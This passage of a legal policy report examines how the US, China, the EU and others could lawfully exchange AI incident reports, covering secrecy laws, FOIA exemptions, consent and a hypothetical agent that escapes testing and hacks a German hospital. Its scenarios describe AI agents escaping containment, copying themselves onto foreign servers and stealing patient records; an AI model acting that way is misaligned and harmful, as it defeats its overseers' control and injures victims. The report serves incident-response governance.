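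A Chinese government body may give a state secret to foreigners only by following separate state rules. The previous version of China's state secrets law required approval from a ministry or provincial authority, and a secrecy agreement with the recipient. The 2024 version refers instead to "relevant state provisions", so an outsider cannot tell from the statute who would approve a transfer to the United States.

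The revision also added "work secrets" to the law. Article 64 defines them as matters that state bodies produce or obtain in their work that are not state secrets but would have "certain adverse effects" if disclosed. This definition could cover almost any unpublished incident report. An embarrassing incident timeline from a Chinese developer would become a work secret once a regulator held it, even if it revealed nothing about national security. The law leaves the detailed handling rules to separate measures.

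China's rule on work secrets restricts individual officials much more than it restricts the government. Under the civil service law, an official who leaks a work secret faces discipline, but if the official's superiors decide to warn the United States, the warning is not a leak. In practice, the rule delays warnings, because an engineer at a regulator must wait for someone senior to clear the message before phoning an American counterpart.

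Article 111 of China's Criminal Law punishes anyone who illegally supplies state secrets or "intelligence" to a foreign body, normally with five to ten years in prison, and with up to life in especially serious cases. China's highest court has interpreted "intelligence" to include unpublished matters that bear on national security and interests, even if they are not classified. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years for arranging the purchase of a database on Chinese oil wells. His supporters said the authorities had classified the database only after the sale. An employee of a Chinese AI company considering warning an American agency would have to take that case into account.

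The same law can also protect information China receives, because one of its categories covers secrets that China has promised a foreign party to keep. If the United States sent a warning in confidence and China accepted that condition, Chinese officials could classify the warning and prosecute anyone who leaked it. American law offers similar protection to foreign warnings given in confidence. Neither side can rely on these protections yet, because the published texts contain no promise of confidentiality.

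### Requests from foreign courts and police

Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, applies nearly the same rule to personal data. A company that breaches Article 36 can be fined up to one million yuan (about $140,000), or up to five million if the consequences are serious.

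Suppose an AI agent running on Alibaba's servers in Hangzhou steals records from a hospital in Texas. The FBI would normally request the server logs through the mutual legal assistance agreement between the two countries. If it asked Alibaba directly, the company would need official consent to hand them over, because China's 2018 law on international criminal assistance bars companies from giving evidence to foreign authorities without it.

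It is less clear whether the two articles would stop Alibaba from answering CAISI, which is neither a court nor a police force. Chinese law does not define what counts as a law-enforcement body for this purpose. A cautious company would still ask for approval, because CAISI could pass the logs to the FBI. Other Chinese rules may also require a security assessment before "important data" leaves the country, whoever receives it.

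These provisions do not forbid the Chinese government to share data. The first sentence of Article 36 requires the authorities to handle foreign requests for data under Chinese law and treaties, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. For the state, that sentence therefore works more like a disclosure gateway than a ban, although it does not cover unprompted warnings.

Other provisions do bind the state. Article 36 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires state bodies to store personal data in China and to carry out a security assessment before sending any abroad. Article 38 of the Data Security Law requires them to keep business secrets confidential and forbids them to give those secrets to others illegally. A Chinese regulator that wanted to send DeepSeek's root-cause analysis to Washington would need a lawful basis or, more simply, DeepSeek's consent.

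### What companies must tell the Chinese state

The Chinese government may learn of an incident sooner than most other governments. Under measures that took effect in November 2025, organisations that run networks must report cybersecurity incidents above a certain severity. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report, and most other companies have four. Central government departments must tell their own cybersecurity office within two hours. Reportable incidents include leaks of more than a million people's data and direct losses of more than five million yuan.

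The report must include an initial assessment of the cause and, where known, how the attacker got in and which flaws it used. An AI agent's break-in at a company like Hugging Face could therefore lead to a useful official report on the day the company discovered it. A chatbot that encouraged a suicide would not lead to a report, because no network or data would be harmed. None of these duties requires reporting to foreign governments.

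Separate rules from 2021 require the maker of a network product to report a software flaw in it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about the flaw. The rules also forbid researchers and companies to give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker.

The best-known case came within months, when an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software used across much of the internet, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software. That report was lawful because the foundation was the maker. But the ministry complained that Alibaba Cloud had not told it promptly, and suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months.

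If a Chinese laboratory's agent escaped through an unknown flaw in American software, the laboratory could likewise tell the American vendor but not CAISI. The ministry itself could tell CAISI, because the ban applies to those who find and publish flaws, not to the authorities that receive the reports.

American officials also have a reason to be cautious about what they tell China. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how flaws reported to the ministry reach bodies connected with China's main civilian intelligence service. A US agency that told Beijing about an unpatched flaw might therefore be helping Chinese hackers. It could avoid most of this risk by waiting until the flaw is fixed, or by describing the agent's behaviour without disclosing the flaw.

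Two Chinese ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, partly to reduce the risk of AI escaping control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The ministries said they would still allow normal international exchanges. If the change goes through, a Chinese developer might also need an export licence to send a detailed root-cause analysis abroad.

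| Chinese rule | Does it bind companies? | Does it bind the government? |
|---|---|---|
| State secrets | Yes | Yes, unless it follows the approval rules |
| Work secrets | Mainly state-owned ones | Yes, but superiors can clear a disclosure |
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Yes | It only guides how authorities handle foreign requests |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | Yes | As above |
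| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 36 | No | Yes; a security assessment comes first |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes, for its own networks |
| Ban on sending flaws abroad | Yes, and researchers too | Not the ministries that receive reports |

### The American rule on bulk data

The United States has fewer rules written with China in mind, and the most important one mainly restricts business. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has limited transactions that give China, Russia or four other countries access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. It bans selling or licensing such data to them and puts security conditions on many contracts with suppliers, employees and investors. The rule applies to health data on more than 10,000 people and to human genetic data on more than 100. It also covers anonymised and encrypted data.

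An incident file could exceed the bulk-data rule's limits if it contained a copied hospital database. But the rule exempts transactions "for the conduct of the official business of the United States Government" by its employees, grantees or contractors. It would therefore not prohibit the FBI from sending China a sample of the stolen records so that Chinese police could look for copies, though the Privacy Act might if the sample came from records that the FBI retrieves by name.

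An American developer acting on its own does not have that exemption, but it could probably warn a Chinese agency free of charge, because the ban covers sales and similar commercial dealings. If it hired a Chinese security firm to clean up after its agent and gave the firm access to the hospital database, the contract would be subject to the rule's security conditions.

### The Wolf Amendment

In 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which restricts work with China by NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Congress has repeatedly renewed it in annual spending laws and later extended it to the National Space Council. The three bodies may not spend money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China unless a later law specifically authorises it.

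An exception applies if the body certifies to Congress, normally 30 days ahead and after consulting the FBI, that the activity carries no risk of giving China information with implications for national or economic security. The body must also certify that the activity will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human-rights violations. This process is slow, so OSTP could use the exception for a planned meeting of the AI dialogue but not to answer a call about an agent that had escaped that morning.

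The executive branch has disputed that Congress can bar OSTP from talks with Chinese officials, and no court has settled the question. OSTP took part in such talks in 2011 despite the ban, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that Congress could not stop the president from using OSTP for diplomacy. Congress's auditor disagreed and found that OSTP had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks.

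The amendment does not cover the Treasury, the State Department or the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. It may still matter because the administration reportedly plans to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. If they joined OSTP, they would need a certification, or have to rely on the Justice Department's constitutional argument, before coordinating with China on an incident. The government would avoid this problem by leaving the channel with the Treasury or giving it to the State Department.

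Since 2000, another statute has forbidden the defence secretary to authorise exchanges with China's armed forces that would create a security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to subjects such as nuclear operations and surveillance. It would probably allow a brief warning that an American military AI agent had malfunctioned, but it might forbid a joint investigation of the cause.

### What could pass through the channel

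Suppose an American developer's agent escapes and copies itself onto rented servers in Guangzhou. A US official could tell China when the agent escaped, which servers seem to be affected, how to recognise the agent and whom to call. The official would have to check that none of this came from a classified source, and would need the developer's consent to share anything confidential. The developer would probably agree, since it wants the copies gone. If a Chinese agent reached servers in Virginia, Chinese officials could send the same kind of message once their superiors had cleared it.

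The rest of the incident file is harder to send in either direction:

- **Root-cause analysis.** American officials need the developer's consent or a statutory gateway, and the licence exceptions for allied governments do not extend to China. Chinese officials face their own duty to protect business secrets, and possibly the law on state secrets.
- **User conversations and victims' records.** The United States could send many of these lawfully, though it might not want to identify Chinese dissidents who use American chatbots. China would have to complete a security assessment first. Either country could use the mutual legal assistance agreement in a criminal case.
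- **Intelligence assessments.** Both sides would need a high-level decision to release classified material to a rival. An American president can make one quickly. In May 2017 Trump told Russia's foreign minister about an Islamic State plot, using intelligence from an ally, and his officials defended the disclosure as within his authority.

The two governments can share some technical indicators more freely than others. Network addresses and a description of the agent's behaviour raise few legal problems if they come from unclassified sources. An explanation of the agent's hacking technique would normally be a controlled export from the United States to China. The exclusion for cyber incident response might cover it if the recipient were China's national response team and the purpose were to repair the damage.

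Companies could do some of this themselves. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed system left out the private sector, although developers and cloud providers usually learn the facts first. In the Guangzhou case, American law would let the developer tell the Chinese hosting company directly that its servers were running a stray agent. The hosting company could shut the agent down at once, but it would need Beijing's approval before sending its logs to the FBI.

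## How can an agreement be drafted so that incident data moves and stays protected?

A promise of secrecy in a memorandum does not stop journalists, courts or legislators in the receiving country from demanding a report. A well-drafted agreement so keeps secrets out of most of what governments exchange and relies on the receiving country's statutes to protect the rest. It also settles the company's consent to sharing before an incident, because afterwards a company that expects lawsuits has good reason to refuse.

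### Freedom-of-information requests

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives "any person" a right to federal agencies' records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws*. If an agency refuses a request and the requester sues, the agency has to justify the refusal. A Berlin journalist who could not get a hospital's incident report from the German authorities could therefore request the copy Germany sent to Washington. The American agency could withhold it only under one of the Act's nine exemptions.

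Exemption 5, which protects internal government memoranda, will usually not help. The Department of Justice's *Lucaj v. FBI* (2017) summarises a case about requests for assistance that American officials sent to Austria and another country. The government argued that it shared a common interest with its foreign partners, but the appeals court ruled that the exemption covers only exchanges within or between American agencies. The D.C. Circuit (2025) later considered messages between the federal government and its allies in lawsuits over a state election law. The government was protecting lawyers' work for those lawsuits, so even a generous reading of the exemption there would do little to protect an ordinary incident report.

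Other exemptions are more useful, and they differ between the three systems.

| What needs protection | United States | United Kingdom | EU institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company secrets | Exemption 4 | Sections 41 and 43 | Commercial interests, unless a public interest overrides them |
| A foreign government's confidential information | Exemption 1 if classified; Exemption 7(D) in law-enforcement files | Section 27, after weighing the public interest | International relations, with no public-interest override |
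| Personal data | Exemptions 6 and 7(C) | Section 40 | Privacy exception |
| Information that another statute keeps secret | Exemption 3 | Section 44 | No separate exception; courts read the two laws together |

Exemption 4 should protect most of a developer's root-cause analysis. The Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The exemption can also cover a secret passed on by a foreign government, because an appeals court held in 1977 that a Soviet state bank was a "person" from whom an agency could obtain information. An agreement should therefore promise confidentiality explicitly, and the sender should mark the passages the developer considers secret.

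A foreign government's own observations are harder to protect because they are not commercial. Exemption 7(D) covers information that would reveal a confidential source, including a "foreign agency or authority" (the wording of a federal rule reproduced by Chan Robles). But it applies only to law-enforcement records, so the FBI could use it for a German police report, while CAISI probably could not. The United States could instead classify the report. The executive order on classification allows lighter handling of some foreign information, so people who need it can read it without a clearance.

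The most dependable protection is a secrecy statute, which Exemption 3 recognises. The FTC has one for material that a foreign agency supplied on condition of confidentiality. According to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 3*, a statute passed after 28 October 2009 qualifies only if it specifically cites the exemption, so Congress would have to include that citation in any new one.

In the UK, the route a report takes can change its protection. Section 23 of the Freedom of Information Act gives an absolute exemption to information from the intelligence agencies, including GCHQ, which the National Cyber Security Centre is part of. A German warning that reached the UK AI Security Institute through the centre would be better protected from disclosure than one Germany sent directly to the institute.

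The EU institutions protect foreign governments' information most firmly. In 2007 the Court of Justice let the Council refuse a request from José María Sison, a Filipino communist leader on an EU sanctions list. He had asked for the documents behind his listing and the names of the states that had supplied some of them. German law would govern a request to a German federal ministry, and it generally requires a company's consent before officials release its secrets.

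### Courts and legislators

Freedom-of-information exemptions do not bind a judge in an ordinary lawsuit. If patients sued a developer in California, they could demand its internal reports and its correspondence with governments, including anything a foreign regulator had sent it. The judge could issue a protective order to keep these documents out of the public file. In a criminal case, American prosecutors must give the defence any important evidence that favours it, even if a foreign government supplied the evidence in confidence.

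British judges decide for themselves whether the public interest in secrecy outweighs a litigant's need for a document, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Conway v Rimmer* (1968). Courts can also demand documents from EU institutions. In *Zwartveld* (1990), a Dutch judge investigating fishing-quota fraud asked the European Commission for its inspectors' reports, and the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to hand them over unless it could show pressing reasons to refuse. A national judge could similarly ask the AI Office for an incident report it had received from abroad.

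Legislators are harder to refuse, because FOIA expressly gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. The Constitution also protects members who publish what they receive. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the secret Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting, and the Supreme Court held that no court could question him about it. In Britain, a House of Commons committee used similar powers in November 2018 to make a visiting American businessman surrender internal Facebook papers that a Californian court had sealed. The committee published many of them the following month.

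Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has been more protective. A parliamentary inquiry wanted the list of search terms that the American NSA had given to German intelligence. In 2016 the court let the government withhold the list, partly because releasing it without American consent could have damaged cooperation between the two countries' agencies. The European Parliament can also set up committees of inquiry, but the Commission may refuse them documents for reasons of secrecy or security.

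No agreement between executives can rule out these demands, so the useful clause is one that sets a procedure for handling them. The recipient should tell the sender about a demand immediately and, where its law allows, resist it or ask the court for a protective order. The sender can then decide what else to put in writing.

### Why companies want limits on use

A root-cause analysis records what a developer knew and which warnings it missed. If CAISI sent one to the EU AI Office, the office might treat it as evidence that the developer had failed to assess its model's risks. The developer would then have helped build a case against itself by cooperating with CAISI, which has no power to punish it.

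Fear of liability discourages reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists it among the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts could not obtain the report. A survey of individual doctors is weak evidence about AI companies, which may have a legal duty to report. But companies that expect litigation may also keep fewer records, which would leave them less to report even when the law requires it.

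A clause limiting use could read as follows: "The recipient may use the report to prevent incidents, repair damage and improve tests. It will not use the report as evidence against the company that supplied it." Several existing schemes have rules of this kind:

- **Aviation.** Pilots and other aviation staff report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names. The US aviation regulator may not use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975.
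- **American cybersecurity.** A 2022 law on reporting attacks against critical infrastructure bars federal and state governments from using information they obtained solely through such a report to punish the company, with an exception where a regulator accepts the same report under its own rules. It also keeps the report out of court.
- **EU cybersecurity.** Under the NIS2 directive, the mere act of notifying an incident does not increase a company's liability. The facts in the notification can still count against it.
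- **India.** National guidelines separate the AI incident database from penalties, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

The U.S. Code lets the FTC share material with a foreign agency only for official law enforcement purposes. This limit prevents commercial or political misuse, but it wouldn't reassure a developer worried that the data could lead to fines.

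A promise not to punish does not guarantee that companies will take part. American railways have a reporting scheme modelled on the aviation one and also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

### The regulator's objection

Regulators reply that they cannot ignore evidence of an offence, and in some countries the law forbids them to ignore it. French officials who learn of a serious offence in the course of their work must tell a prosecutor. German prosecutors must generally investigate once they have enough facts to suspect a crime. An agency in either country could not lawfully keep a promise of silence made in a memorandum.

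The objection is also about fairness. If reporting information made it unusable against the company, a company could disclose its worst conduct first and then claim protection. Enforcement also improves safety. A study cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* found that identity theft complaints fell by about 10% on average where American states made companies report data breaches to the attorney general. This was probably because companies became more careful.

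The EU's Court of Justice found a workable compromise in a 1992 case about Spanish banks. The Commission had gathered information for its own competition inquiry, and Spain's authority wanted to use it under Spanish law. The Court held that the authority could not use the information as evidence, but did not have to ignore it and suffer "acute amnesia". It could open its own investigation based on what it had read, and then collect its own evidence.

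An AI agreement could adopt that rule, with exceptions for deliberate wrongdoing and for hiding an incident. The developer would lose some protection, since a regulator that knows what to ask for will often find it. But the regulator would have to use its own legal powers to get the evidence, and the developer could defend itself in the usual way. For near misses, the agreement could also rule out penalties for honest mistakes, because nobody was harmed and the report may be the only way to learn from them.

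An agreement could also send reports to a body that cannot fine anyone, as American aviation does with NASA. An AI security institute would suit this role. But Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information only with "regulatory authorities", so the Commission may be unable to send reports to the recipient that companies would trust most.

Whichever rule the governments choose, limits on how the data is used need a statute or a binding treaty that courts will apply. A memorandum is not enough, because the US Commerce Department cannot bind California's attorney general by signing one, and a German ministry cannot use one to release prosecutors from their duties.

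### A summary that can leave at once

The simplest approach is to require two documents from the start. The developer or the first authority writes a full report, which stays secret, and a summary that contains nothing anyone needs to protect. American intelligence agencies do something similar when they put a less sensitive version of a report, which officials can pass on, below a "tear line".

A useful summary can be very short. It might report that at 04:10 on 3 March an AI agent under test left its environment through a flaw in a named program and entered at least two outside networks. It might also list the addresses the agent used and the update that closes the flaw. It would leave out how the developer trained the agent and what the victims lost. If officials wait to write the summary until another country asks, lawyers may first spend days redacting the full report.

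The two sides also need to define an incident the same way. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, recommends common incident categories, compatible event records and reliable identification of models, and notes that countries can have these without identical legal systems. An agreement that required sharing only when existing law requires a report would miss some incidents. The *Mapping* study points out that in countries that depend on privacy, telecoms or banking rules, an AI incident may trigger no reporting duty if it involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction.

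An early summary will contain mistakes, so the agreement should provide for corrections. California's law already lets developers amend a report. The full record must also be kept long enough to support any corrections. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, and that this may be too short for an attack that someone prepares slowly through an agent's memory. The agreement could require the authority that sends a summary to ask the developer that same day to preserve its logs.

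### Consent before the incident

Developers can agree in advance to let an institute share their reports. The reporting or testing agreement would name the foreign authorities, the kinds of information and the permitted uses. It might require 24 hours' notice before a transfer, or notice afterwards if lives are at risk. The consent should cover every incident that happens while the agreement is in force, so that a developer cannot withdraw it after an incident.

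Consent of this kind removes the main difficulty under the Trade Secrets Act, the British duty of confidence and Article 78, but it covers only the company's own information. A developer cannot consent on behalf of a hospital whose files its agent copied, a supplier whose chip failed, or the users in a conversation.

Developers might refuse to sign, since most testing agreements are voluntary, but they have a reason to accept. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, predicts that many governments will want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks. A developer may prefer reporting through one agreed channel, with limits on how the information is used, to answering separate demands from thirty authorities while it is handling a serious incident.

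### Onward transfer and deletion

An agreement should name the receiving agency rather than the receiving country, and forbid onward transfer without the sender's consent, as originator control does for intelligence. The usual weakness of such clauses is delay, which the parties can fix by requiring the sender to answer requests within a set time, perhaps two hours for technical indicators and five days for anything else. They can also let the recipient warn a third country without asking if somebody's life is in danger, provided it shares only the incident summary.

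Fixed deletion dates reduce the harm from leaks and later lawsuits, but a clause such as "the recipient will delete the report after twelve months" may be unlawful. American agencies can destroy federal records only under schedules that the National Archives has approved, and a pending lawsuit or FOIA request can require them to keep a document. Negotiators should check that a suitable schedule exists and write exceptions for lawsuits and FOIA requests into the clause, so that the sender doesn't rely on a deletion that never happens.

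It may be safer for the sender to keep the report on its own server and let named foreign officials read it there, without downloading it, than to send them a copy. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that research data which a federal agency had a right to obtain but had never obtained was not an agency record under FOIA. An agency that only reads a foreign report on a screen could similarly argue that it never obtained the report, though a court might answer that the agency has used it. Any notes the agency's staff take would still be records.

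### Aggregate statistics

Statistics raise the fewest legal problems and can cover incidents that governments would never describe individually. Each country could send yearly counts by type of incident, type of system and severity. The parties should agree on a minimum count per category and merge any category that falls below it with another, because a count of one can identify the company.

California's yearly report, which starts in 2027, shows how to write an agreement's exclusions. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, bars the report from including information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. The report goes to the state's legislature and governor. An agreement could add a common table of categories so that officials abroad can compare California's figures with their own.

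### A disclosure gateway in statute

All these tools work better if a statute supports them. An American gateway for AI incidents would need to do at least the following:

- name the agencies that may send reports, and describe the foreign bodies that may receive them, including AI security institutes;
- authorise disclosure of trade secrets for defined safety purposes;
- protect reports that arrive from abroad, and cite FOIA Exemption 3;
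- limit the use of reports as evidence, with exceptions for deliberate wrongdoing;
- require notice to the company, before the transfer if there is time.

A British gateway could follow the same plan. If it also prohibited officials from disclosing the report further, section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act would exempt the report from release without any weighing of the public interest.

Congress could bring California's incident reports into such a system without overriding the state's law. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal reporting rule that is equivalent or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule then meets California's reporting requirement by following it. Its reports would go to a federal agency, which Congress could authorize to share them abroad.

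California may change its own law sooner. In November 2026 the state proposed to expand incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement does not mention foreign governments, but a bill changing the reporting rules could add them as permitted recipients in one line.

Governments would have support from people in the industry for sharing incident data. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements in AI security. The leaders ranked trusted systems for sharing incident reports and threat intelligence second in importance, behind a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI assets.

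### How medical-device regulators exchange reports

Medical-device regulators have used many of these tools for years. Their exchange is part of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose *Medical Devices* (2025) sets out the current rules. The participants are the European Commission and regulators from 26 countries, including the United States, the UK, Germany, Japan and China. According to Pugh and Loh's *IMDRF Publishes Report on Implementation of IMDRF Guidance* (2026), the wider forum also includes Russia, South Korea and Switzerland, but the 2025 rules do not list them as participants in the exchange.

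The exchange is for concerns that have not yet led to a recall. A regulator may send a report about a device that has killed or seriously injured someone, or might if the problem happens again, as long as the case points to a serious threat to public health. It may also report a worrying trend, or ask whether others have seen the same fault. It should not report a single incident unless it has clear implications for public health.

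Suppose the Canadian regulator notices that a heart pump has begun to cause blood clots. It proceeds roughly as follows:

1. **It fills in a standard form in English.** The form identifies the device, its manufacturer and, where relevant, the software version. It describes what happened and says whether the investigation is complete.
2. **It may show the manufacturer a draft,** so that the company can correct technical errors. It is not obliged to.
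3. **It chooses who will see the report.** If it marks the report confidential, it sends it only to regulators with which it has confidentiality arrangements. Otherwise the exchange's secretariat sends it to every participant.
4. **It sets a deadline for answers** if it has asked questions, and later circulates a summary. For a confidential report, the summary must not reveal what any one regulator replied.

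No report may contain data that could identify a patient. A recipient may use the report to assess the risk, but it needs the author's explicit authorisation to release any of it and the author's agreement before contacting the manufacturer. If one regulator takes action against a manufacturer over a critical threat, the secretariat tells all the participants.

The choice in the third step allows the United States and China to belong to the same scheme, because membership gives neither country access to the other's confidential reports. They exchange non-confidential reports and would need a separate arrangement with each other to share more. An AI exchange could begin with a broad membership on the same terms, and pairs of members could agree to share more as they come to trust each other.

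An agreement copied from this scheme would have the same limits. The rules are guidance, so a regulator that doesn't report breaks no law, and they set no deadline for sending a report. The ban on contacting the manufacturer without permission could delay a regulator whose own patients are at risk. Regulators send reports by email, which would be a poor choice for details of an unpatched flaw. They also rely on domestic laws that require manufacturers to report incidents, and most countries have no such law for general-purpose AI.

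AI in medical devices doesn't need a new system for sharing incident data. If diagnostic software began to miss tumours after an update, and this posed a serious threat to public health, regulators could already exchange a report about it.

### Which tier an incident report belongs in

In the medical exchange, whoever writes a report decides how confidential it is. Thurnherr sorts information for AI security institutes more systematically, by asking whether it includes sensitive or proprietary material and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If both answers are clearly no, the information is a "No Brainer", which institutes share by default. If either answer is clearly yes, it is "High Trust" information, which institutes keep from the international network but might share with a close ally. Otherwise, at least one answer is unclear, and the information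 falls in a "Gray Area" where institutes decide case by case.

By this test, definitions of an AI incident are No Brainers, and detailed reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies are High Trust. The framework does not classify other kinds of incident report, such as one about a chatbot that encouraged self-harm. It also sorts information by how dangerous a leak would be and gives no extra weight to urgency, though a report that is normally too sensitive to share may be worth sending while an AI agent is still out of control. The two questions work better if officials apply them to each part of an incident file. For example, the technical indicators from a break-in at a laboratory are often close to No Brainers, while the root-cause analysis of the same event is High Trust.

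### An agent in a German hospital

A hypothetical case shows how the rules work together. An AI agent being tested in California escapes its test environment and hacks into a hospital in Leipzig. It copies 12,000 patient records to the developer's servers and disables the appointment system for a day. Nobody is hurt. The US government wants the hospital's logs to find out what the agent did, and the German government wants the developer's root-cause analysis to find out whether it could happen again. The scenario is plausible, since California's November announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

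In the first hours, the law hardly hinders sharing. A large German hospital must warn the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) of a significant incident within 24 hours. The BSI can tell its American counterpart which addresses the agent used and which commands it ran. American officials can tell German officials when the agent escaped and how to close the flaw it used. If the agent had put patients' lives in immediate danger, SB 53 would have required the developer to inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The statute does not say that the authority must be American, so calling the German police might have been enough, though a careful developer would have called American authorities too.

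The full logs are harder to share because they contain the names of hospital staff and perhaps of patients. German police can send them to the FBI under the EU–US agreement on criminal data if the logs may help a criminal investigation. CAISI would understand the logs best, but it is not a police body, so the GDPR's transfer rules would require either agreed safeguards or an important public interest in that particular transfer. The BSI could avoid most of the problem by removing the names, which CAISI does not need in order to study the agent. The hospital's lawyers will also insist on this step, because doctors and hospital staff who disclose patients' secrets without authority commit an offence under German law.

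Berlin's request depends mainly on the developer. If CAISI holds the root-cause analysis, its staff need the developer's consent to share it, because the Trade Secrets Act makes unauthorised disclosure a crime. California cannot help much. Its emergency-services office may hold a short report if the escape meets one of the law's definitions, but foreign governments are not on the law's list of recipients. Large developers also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The clause on passing reports to other authorities does not mention those summaries.

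The German government may do better to ask the EU's AI Office for the analysis. If the developer offers the model in the EU, the Office can demand the analysis and share it, under the AI Act's secrecy rules, with the German authority that applies the Act. The developer might object that a test before release falls under the research exemption. German prosecutors could use mutual legal assistance instead, but only if they suspected a crime, and the offence of computer intrusion normally requires intent. A developer that wanted to avoid involving prosecutors would have a good reason to give the BSI the analysis voluntarily if the BSI agreed to limit its use.

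The patient records are already in California, and American privacy law does little to stop the developer from returning them to the hospital. The hospital will want every other copy deleted at once, while the FBI may want one as evidence. An agreement could provide for a single sealed copy that investigators may open only with a court's permission and must destroy when the case ends.

In the table, "to Berlin" means from the American side to the German government, and "to Washington" the reverse.

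| Part of the file | Direction | Can go at once | Needs consent or an arrangement | Cannot go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and timeline | To Berlin | Time of escape, systems affected, contacts | The developer's internal timeline | California's report, directly from the state |
| | To Washington | When the hospital noticed, what failed | The hospital's confidential report to the BSI | Patient details that the timeline does not need |
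| Technical indicators | To Berlin | Addresses, signs of the agent, repair advice | Finished attack code, under an export-licence exception | Indicators from a secret source, until an official releases them |
| | To Washington | The agent's addresses and commands | Full logs: to the FBI through the police, to CAISI with safeguards | Patient names, unless they are needed as evidence |
| Root-cause analysis | To Berlin | Published findings; a summary the developer has approved | The full analysis, with the developer's consent | Training methods that CAISI holds and the developer will not release |
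| | To Washington | Advice on the hospital's weak points | The hospital's own technical report, with its consent | The AI Office's confidential file, without consent or an Article 78(5) arrangement |
| User conversations | To Berlin | None exist, because the agent was under test | Test transcripts, with the developer's consent | Classified test prompts, without a release decision |
| | To Washington | None exist | Nothing to send | Nothing to send |
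| Victims' records | To Berlin | A list of the copied files; the hospital's own data | Records of other victims | Other victims' data that Berlin does not need |
| | To Washington | Number of patients, types of data | Individual records as evidence, through the police | The patient database, for CAISI's research |
| Intelligence assessment | To Berlin | An unclassified warning | The classified version, after a release decision | A third country's intelligence, without its consent |
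| | To Washington | An unclassified warning | The classified version, after a German release decision | A third country's intelligence, without its consent |

Better drafting would speed up several of these transfers. If the developer had consented in its testing agreement, CAISI could send the root-cause analysis within days. With an approved arrangement on personal data, the BSI would not have to argue that the public interest justifies sending staff names to CAISI. Both governments could also agree to release their halves at the same time, so that neither has to go first.

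Some entries would not be shared. If the American assessment included a British intercept, the United States and Germany could not agree between themselves to release it, because that decision would belong to the British government.
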